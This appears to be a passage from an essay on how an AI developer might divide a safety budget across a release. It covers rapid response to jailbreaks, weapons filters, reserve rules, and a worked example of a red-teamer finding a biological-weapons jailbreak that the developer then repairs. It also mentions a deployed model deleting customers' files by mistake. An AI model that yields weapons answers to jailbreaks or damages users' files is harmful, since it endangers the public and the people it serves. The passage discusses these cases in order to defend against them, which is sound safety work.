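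The experiment left out the slowest parts of a real response. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers after sending them, so the first attackers would already have got what they wanted. The researchers also chose the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the new filter and adapt. They warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate if a single answer can do substantial harm. Böhme and Moore's model also stops applying in that case.

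The models in that experiment are now old, and later evidence from companies is less controlled. Testers still found an occasional serious jailbreak after Anthropic redesigned its weapons filters, so a developer that has fixed every known attack should reserve some effort for new ones.

### A procedure for one release

Suppose a developer has 100 staff-weeks to spend on safety work for a new model and counts seven stages in its pipeline. The figures below are illustrative.

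For each kind of harm, the developer should first estimate how much damage attackers or accidents could do before a repair was ready. If the damage would be catastrophic or permanent, or would happen faster than the developer could respond, protection has to be in place before anyone is exposed to the risk. Protection against weight theft, for example, has to be in place before the weights exist. The developer should fund these protections first, and delay or restrict the release if the budget can't cover them.

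It can then divide the work like this:

| Part of the budget | Staff-weeks | Supported by evidence | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for every stage | 35 (five each) | Anthropic's incidents happened at a stage that its earlier push had overlooked | The size of the minimum, and whether it should be equal |
| Ranked risks | 40 | Targeted filters stopped far more weapons-related attacks than refusal training did | The ranking, which relies heavily on expert estimates |
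| Reserve for new findings | 25 | Weak points move between versions, and in theory more uncertainty favours holding more back | The size of the reserve |

The minimum covers at least one check at each stage and someone to respond when it finds a problem. Five weeks isn't enough for every control. If a data filter is useless below a certain strength, the developer should either add enough time from the ranked share to make it work or spend the five weeks on something that works at a small scale, such as recording where the data came from.

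The ranked share goes wherever the next week of work is likely to reduce expected harm the most. If the developer has little confidence in its ranking, it should put more of this share into general safeguards such as sandboxing. The evaluation team can split its tests the same way, running 30 in every category and dividing the rest by severity and by what the first tests find.

The reserve needs rules, because a team that is behind schedule will always have a use for it. The developer should write them before testing starts, when nobody yet knows whose work they will delay:

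| What happens | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A test produces a serious failure in a severe category | Holds the release, repairs the weakness and runs at least 300 new tests |
| The forecast risk would exceed the limit before a repair could be ready | Restricts access immediately, then works on the repair |
| One weakness affects several categories, or two stages produce it together | Uses the reserve for a general safeguard or a joint test of both stages |
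| Nobody has dealt with a serious alert by the deadline | Stops the activity that caused the alert |
| A category passes all its tests | Moves its extra tests elsewhere but keeps the minimum |

The first rule uses the 3/n bound, so its arithmetic is sound if the tests are independent and realistic, but whether 1% is low enough is a judgement about severity. The second follows from Clymer and colleagues' argument about response times, but its risk limit and forecast both depend on expert estimates. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for having a rule about alerts, but it doesn't show what the deadline should be. The third and fifth rules are judgements based on how weaknesses and tests work, and no experiment has compared them with alternatives.

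Suppose a red-teamer, six weeks before release, takes eight hours to find a jailbreak that gets answers about biological weapons. The developer's risk estimate had assumed it would take 60. The developer holds the release and moves ten weeks of work from the reserve to the filter. It retrains the filter on variations of the jailbreak and keeps a separate set of attacks for testing. In the first retest, four of 300 attacks succeed, so the team repairs the filter again. In the second, none of 300 new attacks succeeds. The developer also repeats its tests on harmless requests, because a filter that refused everything would pass the attack tests too.

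That leaves 15 weeks in the reserve. After release, monitoring shows that the model sometimes deletes customers' files by mistake. The files can be restored from backups and each case does little harm, so the developer keeps the service running, spends five weeks tightening file permissions, and keeps the other ten for later discoveries. If another serious jailbreak used up those ten weeks, the developer would have to take people from other work or restrict the model, since it could no longer count on repairing the next weakness in time.

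For its next model, the developer should rank the risks again and record how long it took to notice and repair each weakness. If repairs it expected to take two weeks took six, it should put more effort into safeguards before the next release and rely less on fixing problems afterwards.
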